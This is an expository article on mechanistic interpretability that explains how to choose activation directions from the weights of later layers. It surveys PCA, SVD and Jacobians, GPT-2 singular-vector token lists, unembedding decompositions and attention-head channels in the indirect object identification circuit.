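# Activation bases defined by what later weights respond to

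## Why let later layers choose a layer's directions

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector, f. If f contains d numbers, it is a point in d-dimensional space. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and its weights, which are the numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards.

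Such an explanation needs variables. A direction in activation space can supply one, because the dot product of f with a fixed vector in that direction is a single number that varies with the input. But a layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and infinitely many directions, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. One family of rules chooses the directions that later weights respond to.

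### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each token then has a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, which means taking dot products with fixed vectors, and adds its result back in. The stream has 768 dimensions in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and tens of thousands in the largest models.

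The layers come in pairs. If h is the residual stream before a pair, then, leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update as

h′ = h + Attention(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel, each reading from the stream at some tokens and writing to it at another. One matrix, W_V, determines what a head reads, and another, W_O, determines how it writes the result. The second layer of the pair, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of σ are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions.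 After the last pair of layers, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from those scores.

### Why single neurons are poor units

Many neurons make poor variables because they are polysemantic, even though the network computes each one separately. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated, and changing its value alters the model's behaviour with respect to all of them.

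*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) took a network trained on handwritten digits and collected the images that activated single units most strongly, then did the same for random directions in the layer. In both cases, the images for a given direction shared visible traits, such as a stroke or a loop in the same place, and the paper concluded that the neuron axes were no better than random ones for inspecting the layer. Since the top-scoring images can look coherent even along a random direction, their coherence is weak evidence that a direction is special, and a new basis has to do better than some baseline.

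The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along nearly orthogonal directions. Each neuron then helps represent many features. The residual stream is certainly short of space. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Still, Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as only a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can arise even where a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

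As an alternative to superposition, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, describe the possibility that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but that the features don't line up with the neurons. The right rotation of the axes would then be enough to find them. A method that returns an ordinary basis, with at most d directions for d dimensions, relies on this possibility, whereas sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries that usually have more entries than the layer has dimensions, assume superposition.

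### Activations alone do not fix a basis

Suppose the next layer computes Wf, where W is a matrix of weights. Take any invertible matrix A, let the layer hold Af in place of f, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then receives

(WA⁻¹)(Af) = Wf,

which is exactly what it received before. A may rotate the axes, stretch some of them and shrink others, or do all of this at once. The activations look quite different afterwards and the function is the same.

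In a whole transformer, the change has to reach every matrix that touches the residual stream, and the normalisation steps limit which changes are allowed. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change that quantity, so rotating all the matrices together leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, as *ARO* (2026) explains. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a real language model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They applied a random rotation, or its transpose, to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's test loss (a measure of prediction error) was about 3.02 nats, and it changed by less than it does between training runs with different random seeds.

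Stretching is harder to implement in a complete transformer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) considers a stream that is rescaled by a different factor at each depth. A network with the rescaled stream can compute the same function, but it needs an extra multiplier on the path that carries the stream past each layer, which a standard transformer doesn't have.

The neurons inside an MLP have meaningful axes, called a privileged basis, because σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. The residual stream has no privileged basis in principle, but trained models show traces of one. In large transformers, a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each weight separately. When they trained models with random rotations between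 the stream and the layers, the models performed just as well and the unusually large values disappeared from the stream. These coordinates therefore seem to be a by-product of training that the computation does not need.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) respond to freedoms like these by proposing to look for a description of the network that stays the same whenever a change to the weights leaves the output the same. In an attention head, for example, only the product of W_O and W_V affects the output, so many different pairs of matrices implement the same head, and studying either matrix alone can mislead. This follows from algebra. They also expect the new description to be easier to interpret, but that is a conjecture, since a description can be free of arbitrary choices and still mean nothing to a person.

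### PCA, SVD and the Jacobian

Three standard tools recur in the proposals, and they differ in what they take as input.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only a layer's activations to choose directions, and ignores the weights of later layers. It takes activation vectors from many inputs, subtracts their mean and computes the covariance matrix C, which records how the coordinates vary together. The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the v that maximizes this variance, and each later component maximizes it among directions orthogonal to all earlier ones.

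Singular value decomposition, or SVD, splits a matrix into simple pieces. When the matrix is W, the calculation needs no activations at all. It rewrites W as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the u's are too, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are never negative. (These σ's are numbers and have nothing to do with the nonlinear function σ above.) Applied to an activation vector, each piece does three things. It takes the dot product of f with the input direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the gain σᵢ, and sends it out along uᵢ. The input directions are the right singular vectors. Of all unit vectors, v₁ is the one that W lengthens most, and W erases any direction whose gain is zero. PCA is itself an SVD of another matrix, the one whose rows are the centred activation vectors.

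SVD of a weight matrix describes a linear step completely, but the path from one layer to a later one is usually nonlinear. The Jacobian J describes how small changes carry through that path. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th number in the later layer with respect to the j-th number in the earlier one, so a small change δ in f shifts the later layer by about Jδ. If the later layer is Wf, then J equals W for every input. For a single ReLU neuron with output max(0, w·f + b), J is the row w when w·f + b is positive and a row of zeros when it is negative, so the same direction can have a large effect for one input and none for another.

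*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that scaling up a layer's activations, without changing their direction, can switch later neurons on or off and so change the direction of activations in later layers. Because Jacobians depend on the input in this way, a method that uses them has to choose which inputs to compute them at and how to combine the results.

### Reading directions and writing directions

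A feature has two vectors, a reading direction and a writing direction. The reading direction is the vector whose dot product with f gives the feature's value. The writing direction is the vector by which f changes when that value rises by one. In an MLP, each neuron reads from the residual stream along its row of W₁ and writes to it along its column of W₂.

If all the features of a layer lie along perpendicular unit vectors, each feature's reading and writing directions coincide. Otherwise they differ. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and writes two features, with values a and b, along (1, 0) and (1, 1) respectively. The activation vector is then (a + b, b). Recovering a requires subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so the reading direction of the first feature is (1, −1), at 45 degrees to its writing direction. Reading along (1, 0) would give a + b instead.

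In an SVD of W, the right singular vector vᵢ is a reading direction in the earlier layer, and the left singular vector uᵢ is a writing direction in the later one. These roles swap during backpropagation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that a matrix sends gradients back along the same directions in which it reads activations. The distinction between reading and writing determines how to interpret an experiment. Finding the texts that score highest on a vector tests it as a reading direction, while adding the vector to the residual stream and observing the output tests it as a writing direction. A vector that passes one test may fail the other.

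### Variance without influence

PCA can pick the wrong directions. Suppose a layer has two dimensions that vary independently, with variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The next layer has a single unit, with weights (0.01, 2). Multiplying a quantity by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight.

| | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in this layer | 100 | 1 |
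| Weight in the next layer | 0.01 | 2 |
| Contribution to the next layer's variance | 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 | 2² × 1 = 4 |

PCA ranks the first axis highest because it accounts for 99% of the variance in the layer, but that axis supplies only about a quarter of one percent of the variance in the next unit. Keeping only the top principal component would discard nearly everything the next layer uses. The SVD of the weight row works in this case because its only right singular vector with nonzero gain is roughly (0.005, 1), almost exactly the second axis.

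The ranking by variance also depends on the arbitrary scale of each coordinate. Suppose the layer's second coordinate were 20 times larger and the matching weight shrank from 2 to 0.1. The network would compute the same function, but the second axis would have variance 400 and PCA would rank it first. The gain of the weight row would also change, dropping from 2 to about 0.1. Only the contribution to the next layer would stay the same, at 0.1² × 400 = 4.

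Weights alone can mislead in the opposite way. If the second axis had a variance of 0.000001 instead of 1, its large weight would multiply values that barely vary, and the first axis would contribute more to the next layer. Some proposals therefore look for coordinates that account for both variance and sensitivity.

Variance is a poor guide to influence in real models too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component in the middle layers of ten language models held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. In GPT-2 the figure was 97%. Fixing that component at its overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.929 to 4.728, while doing the same to the second component raised it to 4.219. The first component had roughly thirty times the variance of the second, or more, but fixing it increased the loss by less than three times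 as much.

Most of that variance reflects whether a token comes first in the text. When Delisle and Tan set the component to its average for each position, which preserves this information and discards the rest, the loss barely changed, to 3.933. So the direction does have influence, though much less than its share of the variance suggests. High-variance directions can still matter a lot. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, they found that fixing the first component at its overall average raised the loss from 2.578 to 8.443.

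Directions with little variance can also carry useful information. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examined the directions that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) use to tell true statements from false ones. On five of nine tasks, the truth direction held about 0.5% to 1.1% of the variance, while the highest-variance direction at right angles to it held 28% to 43%. On two other tasks, the truth direction held more than that direction. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Establishing that requires examining the weights or the Jacobian, or running an experiment that changes the activations.

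### Two tests for any proposed basis

We can calculate how much a direction influences later layers, but we need experiments to find out whether choosing directions this way gives useful ones. Two questions apply to every proposal.

One test is whether people find the directions interpretable. Researchers usually check by listing the texts that score highest and lowest along a direction, or by passing the direction through the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. In early work on the singular vectors of GPT-2's weights, people labeled such lists by hand. PCA is a natural baseline because it ignores later layers, and a method that uses them ought to do better.

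The other is whether the directions change with the input distribution, the collection of inputs over which one averages activations or Jacobians. The SVD of a weight matrix uses no inputs, so its directions don't change. PCA can depend heavily on the inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 96.6% of the variance over all tokens. When they left out the first token of each text and recomputed the components, the top one held 2.9%. The same change made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stayed at 99.7%, so a check on one model is weak evidence about another. Methods that average Jacobians can also depend on the inputs, because a ReLU neuron that is off for every text in the sample contributes nothing to the average, even if it would respond strongly to other text.

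## Singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices

The most direct way to derive a layer's directions from later weights is to take the SVD of a matrix that reads from the residual stream and use its right singular vectors. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, decomposed matrices throughout the GPT-2 family and reported that most of the leading singular vectors had a recognisable theme. Their evidence depends on a method for turning a direction into a list of words.

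### Reading weights through the vocabulary

The unembedding normally scores tokens from the final residual stream, but it can multiply any vector of the same length. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) used this in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* to interpret weights without running the model. For a writing direction, the scores show which tokens it would promote if it reached the end of the network unchanged. Dar and colleagues treat a reading direction as a detector whose dot product with a token's embedding shows how strongly it would respond to that token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so one calculation covers both cases.

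They tested the idea by running GPT-2-medium on 60 film reviews. For each layer, they took the most active weight vectors and counted how many of the top 100 tokens for the layer's output also appeared in those vectors' lists of top tokens. The overlap was higher than with an output picked at random. They also trained the smallest GPT-2 to judge whether reviews were favourable, then projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. Changes to the matrices that read from the stream often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but changes to W₂ and W_O, which write to the stream, did not.

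Single neurons gave weaker results. Dar and colleagues drew their examples from neurons whose reading and writing lists shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens, and only about 5% of neurons met that condition. When Millidge and Black tried the method on neurons, most of the lists mixed unrelated tokens. They then applied the same readout to singular vectors instead.

### From a matrix to a list of tokens

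Most of their examples come from GPT-2-medium, which has 24 blocks, each with an attention layer of 16 heads and an MLP. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a weight matrix and compute its SVD.
2. Keep the singular vectors that have one entry per dimension of the residual stream.
3. Multiply each of them by the unembedding, which gives a score for each of about 50,000 tokens.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and judge whether they share a theme.

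SVD doesn't fix the sign of a singular vector, because uᵢvᵢᵀ equals (−uᵢ)(−vᵢ)ᵀ. The lowest-scoring tokens are therefore as worth examining as the highest-scoring ones.

Step 2 treats reading and writing directions alike, although they answer different questions.

| Matrix | Maps | Singular vectors in the stream | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | stream to neurons | right | what the MLP reads |
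| W₂ | neurons to stream | left | what the MLP writes |
| W_O W_V | stream to stream | right and left | what a head reads (right) and writes (left) |

Only the reading directions measure how sensitive later weights are to the residual stream. The gain on a writing direction measures how much a matrix can change the stream in that direction, and it would be the same even if no later layer responded to the change.

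Whether an attention head reads along its left or right singular vectors depends on the order of multiplication. GPT-2's code multiplies row vectors, so a head computes fW_VW_O, reading along the left singular vectors and writing along the right ones. With column vectors, these roles are reversed. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses the row-vector convention to decompose the heads of CLIP, an image-and-text model. Millidge and Black listed tokens for the right singular vectors. If they kept GPT-2's order of multiplication, their lists for attention heads show what the heads write. Their hand-labelled MLP lists come from W₁ and show what the MLPs read.

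### What the lists contained

In one head in block 22 of GPT-2-medium, the leading vectors covered different parts of a broad subject. One listed words about writing, others covered recordings, journals and newspapers, and another was mostly about social media, especially Twitter. A different head in the same block had no common subject, but its individual vectors still gave clear lists of words about frost, rain, dogs and killing. Some heads produced mostly punctuation or nothing recognisable. The matrices that determine which tokens a head attends to gave poor lists throughout. Millidge and Black suspected that those matrices respond more to word order and syntax than to meaning, which a list of tokens would not reveal.

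They judged 70% to 80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks to be highly interpretable. For a more careful count, they spent about six hours labelling 960 token lists, one for each of the first 40 input directions of W₁ in all 24 blocks. A list passed if roughly 70% to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme. Lists that clearly mixed several themes failed.

The pass rate rose almost steadily with depth. Before about block 5, most directions failed, and those that passed often concerned word endings, numbers or fragments of split words. Within each matrix, the first singular vector usually failed, the next ones often passed, and the rate then declined until MLP lists stopped making sense by about the hundredth vector. Directions that made sense ran out sooner in attention heads. A head in GPT-2-medium passes everything through 64 dimensions, so its matrix has at most 64 nonzero singular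 values.

The first vector failed because it usually had the most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the" and "and", at one end and the least frequent at the other. So the direction with the highest gain, which the method ranks as most important, mainly tracks how common a token is.

As a control, Millidge and Black applied the procedure to matrices of random Gaussian numbers and found no themes. Random directions had looked coherent in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but the unembedding evidently does not turn every direction into a themed list. A stronger test would check whether the singular vectors of a trained matrix produce clearer themes than random rotations of those vectors, or than the principal components of the activations. Millidge and Black reported neither comparison.

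Themed lists can also arise without a neural network. Latent semantic analysis, an older technique for searching documents, takes the SVD of a table of how often each word appears in each document, and the resulting directions also have themes. A themed list is therefore good evidence that a weight matrix reflects which words occur together, but weaker evidence that the network computes with that theme as a unit.

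### Labels from GPT-3

At the same pace, labelling 50 directions by hand for every attention head in GPT-2-medium would take about 100 hours, so Millidge and Black automated the labelling. They prompted GPT-3 to name a common theme for each list or report that there was none, then used a second prompt to check the answer. They counted a direction as interpretable only if the answers to both prompts agreed. They applied this method to the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2.

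In GPT-3's labels, as in the human labels, the share of directions labelled interpretable rose with depth, from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones. Unlike the human labels, GPT-3's showed no dip at the first vector and no decline afterwards, with 70–80% of directions labelled interpretable at every rank up to 30. Millidge and Black called this difference a major inconsistency.

The prompt may be part of the explanation. One of its worked examples was a list of very common words and punctuation marks, with the model answer that most of these words are prepositions. The first singular vector produces this sort of list, and the human labellers had rejected it. The example can't explain why the pass rate stayed level at higher ranks. Millidge and Black also noticed that GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists, a bias that the checking prompt only partly corrected.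 But they described their own labels as noisy and sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer. Both methods support the increase with depth.

### Removing a direction from the weights

An SVD is a sum of separate pieces, so a researcher can delete one of them. Subtracting piece i from a matrix M gives

M̂ = M − σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ,

and leaves the other singular vectors and gains as they were. Millidge and Black did this to a head in block 22 that had one direction for fire and another for ice. They gave the model a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire". Deleting the fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it.

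The experiment shows that the direction affects the output as its list suggests, which the list alone could not establish. However, it is a small test in a head near the end of the network, where a direction passes through few later layers before reaching the unembedding. Deleting a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior, because many heads and MLPs contribute to the same prediction. Later studies, including *Beyond Components* (2025), test singular directions within the circuits that perform a whole task.

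### The same decomposition in image networks

A few months before Millidge and Black's work, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) applied SVD to image classifiers in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*. A convolutional layer has d filters, each with c channels of k × k weights, so its weights form a four-dimensional array. To get a matrix, Praggastis and colleagues flatten each filter into one row, which gives d rows and ck² columns. Each filter slides across the image, and they flatten each patch it covers in the same way. Multiplying the matrix by a flattened patch gives the response of every filter at that position, and the right singular vectors are the patch patterns to which the filters jointly respond most.

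In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer has 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights and one channel. Flattening the filters gives a 32 × 9 matrix with nine right singular vectors, each producing a map of where its pattern occurs in the image. A convolution can also be written as a matrix that takes the whole image as input, but this matrix repeats every filter at every position. For the second layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, it has about 3.2 million singular values, compared with 64 for the flattened filters.

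The directions come from the weights alone, as in GPT-2, but Praggastis and colleagues used images to interpret them. In most of their examples, they called a direction significant for a class if its average signal passed a threshold in at least 75% of the images of that class. They then generated images meant to produce a strong signal along that direction.

Brown later compared these results with those from image networks, where the top singular direction was also systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In VGG-16 it tended to encode something like fur or hair, a texture shared by many classes. Like GPT-2's frequency direction, it has the highest gain but encodes something widespread that does little to tell inputs apart. Brown also found that singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than single neurons, but asked whether the method might suit transformers better,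 since their residual stream is linear.

### When singular values nearly coincide

Singular vectors are well defined only if their singular values differ. Suppose two pieces of a matrix have the same gain σ. Their sum is

σu₁v₁ᵀ + σu₂v₂ᵀ = [u₁ u₂] (σI) [v₁ v₂]ᵀ,

where I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. For any 2 × 2 rotation R, the identity equals RRᵀ, so the same sum is also

[u₁ u₂] R (σI) Rᵀ [v₁ v₂]ᵀ = σu₁′v₁′ᵀ + σu₂′v₂′ᵀ,

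with [u₁′ u₂′] = [u₁ u₂]R and [v₁′ v₂′] = [v₁ v₂]R. The rotated vectors are still perpendicular and still have unit length, so they are an equally valid answer. With a rotation of 45 degrees, v₁′ is (v₁ + v₂)/√2. If v₁ listed words about fire and v₂ words about dogs, v₁′ would list both. The matrix determines the plane that contains the two vectors, but no particular pair of axes within it.

Exact ties between singular values are rare in trained networks, and Praggastis and colleagues assume there are none. Near-ties cause almost the same problem, because a slight change to the weights can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 9.9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular vectors along the axes. Changing both zeros to 0.05 rotates them by 22.5 degrees. If the second diagonal entry were 5 instead of 9.9, the same change would rotate them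 by about half a degree.

Readers of Millidge and Black's work raised this objection because a graph seemed to show a head's singular values at nearly the same level. The graph was misleading because it continued past the 64th value, where the values drop to almost zero, and that drop made the earlier values look flat. When Millidge redrew it, the values declined roughly exponentially to about 0.6 at the 64th, and none was very close to its neighbour. This answers the extreme form of the objection, but the gaps between neighbours are still modest. If the values fell from 10 to 0.6, for example, each would be about 4% smaller than the one before, and a change to the weights of similar size could mix neighbouring vectors. Adding a little noise to the matrix and repeating the SVD would directly test which lists survive.

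### More features than directions

SVD returns no more directions than the matrix's rank, which is 64 for an attention head in GPT-2-medium and 1,024 for an MLP. If the residual stream holds many thousands of features in superposition, most of them can't have their own singular vector.

The directions must also be perpendicular, which causes errors even when there are few features. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose input weights are unit vectors a and b, with a · b = 0.6. The right singular vectors of its weight matrix point along a + b and a − b, not along a or b, and have gains of about 1.26 and 0.63. The unembedding would tend to map a + b to a mix of both neurons' tokens, and a − b to a ranking with one neuron's tokens at the top and the other's at the bottom.

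Millidge and Black found singular vectors in GPT-2 with opposite themes at their two ends, such as fire and ice. They suggested that the network stores opposites on a single axis because they seldom occur together. That may be right, but the example above shows that SVD can put two themes at opposite ends of one vector even if the network reads each along its own direction. Millidge conceded that SVD can't recover densely packed features, but he argued that a singular vector may still be a useful average of related features if the network stores them close together. Many of the lists fit that description, since they have a broad theme and assorted members.

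### What the token lists miss

A list of top tokens keeps only a small part of a direction. Millidge and Black tried to reconstruct singular vectors from the vectors' top tokens and reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rest of the vector could encode something that no short list of words captures.

For writing directions, the readout also relies on the assumption that later layers do not change the vector. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 blocks. They added writing directions to the residual stream, measured how every token's final score changed, and compared the changes with the readout using rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the readout puts all tokens in the same order as the measured changes.

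| Blocks | MLP directions | Attention directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For early MLPs, a direction's token list is almost useless for predicting its effect on the output. The list and the effect agree strongly only in the last block. Manvi and Tajreen used at most eight short texts and one intervention strength, so the exact figures could shift, but the gap between the first blocks and the last is large. A writing direction in an early block may therefore have a clear function even if its token list is meaningless.

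The same argument applies less well to reading directions. At the first MLP, the residual stream still consists largely of token embeddings, so dot products with embeddings should be a fair guide to what the MLP responds to. Yet the hand labels for W₁ were poor in the early blocks. The readout's bias towards late layers probably does not explain all of the rise with depth, and early MLPs may actually process word fragments and syntax.

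Layer normalisation causes another error. Before each MLP, GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Millidge and Black left this step out, as did Dar and colleagues, who argued that normalisation changes a vector's length but not its direction. That is true of the rescaling, but the learned weights can change the direction. If a neuron's row in W₁ is (1, 1) and the learned weights are 1 and 3, the neuron responds to the stream along (1, 3). Multiplying the learned weights into W₁ before taking the SVD would fix this part of the error, but the rescaling depends on the input, so no single matrix can represent it. Dar and colleagues found that skipping normalisation worked well in practice when they projected weights, so the error may be small for token lists. It could be larger for the ranking of directions by gain.

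### Newer work on MLP weights

In 2026 Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak returned to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. They split the weight matrices into what they call detector-effector units. In each unit, a singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls the strength of a second vector, which affects the output. They then use Subspace Contribution Analysis to measure how much each unit directly contributes to a given prediction. This goes further than token lists because it tests which directions the model uses on a particular input.

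Xue and Andrzejak compare SVD with sparse autoencoders and with cross-layer transcoders, which are trained substitutes for a model's MLPs. They report that SVD identifies the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster while staying faithful to the original weights. The speed is easy to believe, since SVD involves no training. The faithfulness is guaranteed because the pieces add up exactly to the original matrix. Many other ways of splitting a matrix have the same property, so it doesn't show that the singular vectors are the units the network uses.

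Manvi and Tajreen doubt that SVD of a whole matrix finds the best directions. They cut the columns of each matrix into tiles and decomposed each tile separately. They ran Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and measured how much of a layer's output lay along each direction, as a share beyond that for a random direction. In the attention layer of block 6, this excess averaged 0.346 for directions from tiles and 0.097 for directions from the whole matrix. In the MLP of the same block, the averages were 0.107 and 0.016.

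The gap doesn't show that SVD of the whole matrix misses most of what the layer writes, because finding the same strong direction repeatedly raises the average. At the default settings, the attention comparison used eight directions. If eight directions are perpendicular, their shares can't add up to more than the whole output, so they can't average more than one eighth, or 0.125. The tiled directions averaged 0.346, which is possible only if directions from different tiles nearly coincide. Tiling seems to find one dominant writing direction several times. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares do add up, and eight of them averaging 0.097 would cover more than three quarters of the output.

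### The SVD of the unembedding

The unembedding is the last matrix to read the residual stream. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) computes its SVD in three models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. If W is the unembedding, then Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, so passing the reading direction vᵢ through the unembedding gives each token a score equal to σᵢ times its entry in the left singular vector uᵢ. No later layer can interfere, so this avoids the main weakness of the token readout.

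Miyashita took the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 singular vectors and measured the tokens' coherence by averaging the cosine similarity between their unembedding rows.

| Model | Mean coherence | Largest gain divided by second largest | Tokens in the most coherent vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 1.90 | Punctuation and common words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 3.82 | English spellings from before the nineteenth century |
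| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | 5.92 | Korean characters |

Many of the lists have a clear theme. GPT-OSS-120B has one vector for software terms such as "Dependencies" and "Arguments", and Gemma-2-2B has one for adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". The list for the first vector in GPT-OSS-120B contains commas, brackets and words like "the" and "and", much as in GPT-2's attention heads.

The top tokens for Gemma's first vector are old spellings with the long s, a letter that looks like an f. Miyashita concludes that Google trained the model on a large volume of digitised historical text. A simpler possibility is that Gemma and GPT-OSS-120B have a similar frequency axis, and Miyashita's lists show opposite ends of it. In GPT-2, the two ends of the first vector held the most and the least frequent tokens, and old spellings are rare in modern text. Miyashita lists only the top end of each vector,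 which could be either one because SVD leaves the sign arbitrary. Listing the lowest-scoring tokens as well would help to settle the question.

A high coherence score does not guarantee that the tokens share a meaning. The score compares tokens that already share a large component along vᵢ, so their rows are alike to some extent by construction. Rarity can raise the score further, because tokens missing from the training data end up with rows that all point the same way, as Miyashita notes elsewhere in the paper. The tokens in the Korean lists, for example, have a script in common but little else.

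Near-equal singular values may explain some of the differences between the models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the second to twentieth values fall only from 22.88 to 14.31, so each is on average less than 3% smaller than the one before. Most of Qwen's lists mix unrelated languages and subjects, which Miyashita attributes to broad and lightly curated training data. SVD would also produce mixed lists if it had rotated neighbouring directions into one another. Between the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, the list for Qwen's second vector changed from brackets to a mixture of words in several languages, while Gemma-2-2B's lists stayed the same. Miyashita reads the change in Qwen as a reorganisation of its vocabulary, but with singular values this close together, a small update to the weights could have rotated the singular vectors with little effect on which tokens the model predicts.

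## Weight-only directions in attention heads and bilinear layers

Token lists alone can't show that a network uses a singular vector as a unit. Stronger tests are possible for the matrix that determines which tokens an attention head attends to, and for a kind of MLP called a bilinear layer. Both compute sums of terms, each the product of two dot products. Their weights therefore give the exact directions they read from without any data, and researchers can change the activations along those directions and observe the effect.

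### How an attention score splits into channels

An attention head copies information to one token, the destination, from that token and earlier ones, the sources. Let x be the residual stream at the destination and y the stream at one source. Leaving out biases and a constant factor, the head gives this pair the score

xᵀΩy, with Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

where W_Q (for "query") and W_K (for "key") are learned matrices. A function called softmax then turns the scores of all the sources into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The SVD of Ω splits the score into a sum:

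xᵀΩy = σ₁(x · u₁)(v₁ · y) + σ₂(x · u₂)(v₂ · y) + …

Each term is a separate channel through which the head reads the destination along uₖ and the source along vₖ, so both kinds of singular vector are reading directions. The channel raises the attention score when the two dot products have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. Each head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 channels.

Millidge and Black got poor token lists from these matrices, so we need other evidence for the channels. A channel's gain is also a poor guide to its importance, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A channel that adds the same amount to every source's score has no effect on attention, however high its gain.

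### Signals between heads

Most of the tests use a task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that appears only once. In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does this. Mover heads copy a name from the prompt to the output, and inhibition heads stop them from copying the repeated name. The inhibition heads must therefore send a signal to the mover heads through the residual stream.

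Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for this signal in the weights. They split what each inhibition head writes into singular pieces and calculated how strongly a mover head's Ω reads each piece. Their measure is the size of the product of two matrices divided by the product of their sizes, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single piece the gain cancels, which leaves

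‖Ωᵀw‖ / ‖Ω‖,

where w is the piece's writing direction. The measure therefore ranks directions by how strongly a later head reads them, regardless of how strongly the earlier head writes them.

The scores were mostly noise between whole heads but much clearer between single pieces and heads. One piece of head 8.6 (head 6 of layer 8, counting from zero) scored five standard deviations above that head's average. Merullo and colleagues then deleted pieces and measured how much more mover head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the best-scoring piece from a single inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%. Keeping only the best-scoring piece of each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the piece with the highest gain reduced it to 0.04. In this circuit, what a later head reads is a much better guide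 to which pieces matter than gain is.

Another experiment replaced an inhibition head's output with multiples of a single writing direction. Depending on the sign of the multiple, the mover head attended less to the first or the second name in the prompt, whatever the names were. The direction encodes a position in the prompt, which a list of words would not show.

The same signal matters when the model must find the one item missing from a repeated list. When Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition pieces to values chosen for the position of the correct item, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Because they used the answer to choose the values, this shows control over the mechanism but doesn't give the model a way to do better by itself. The method failed for another known pair of heads, in which no single piece stood out.

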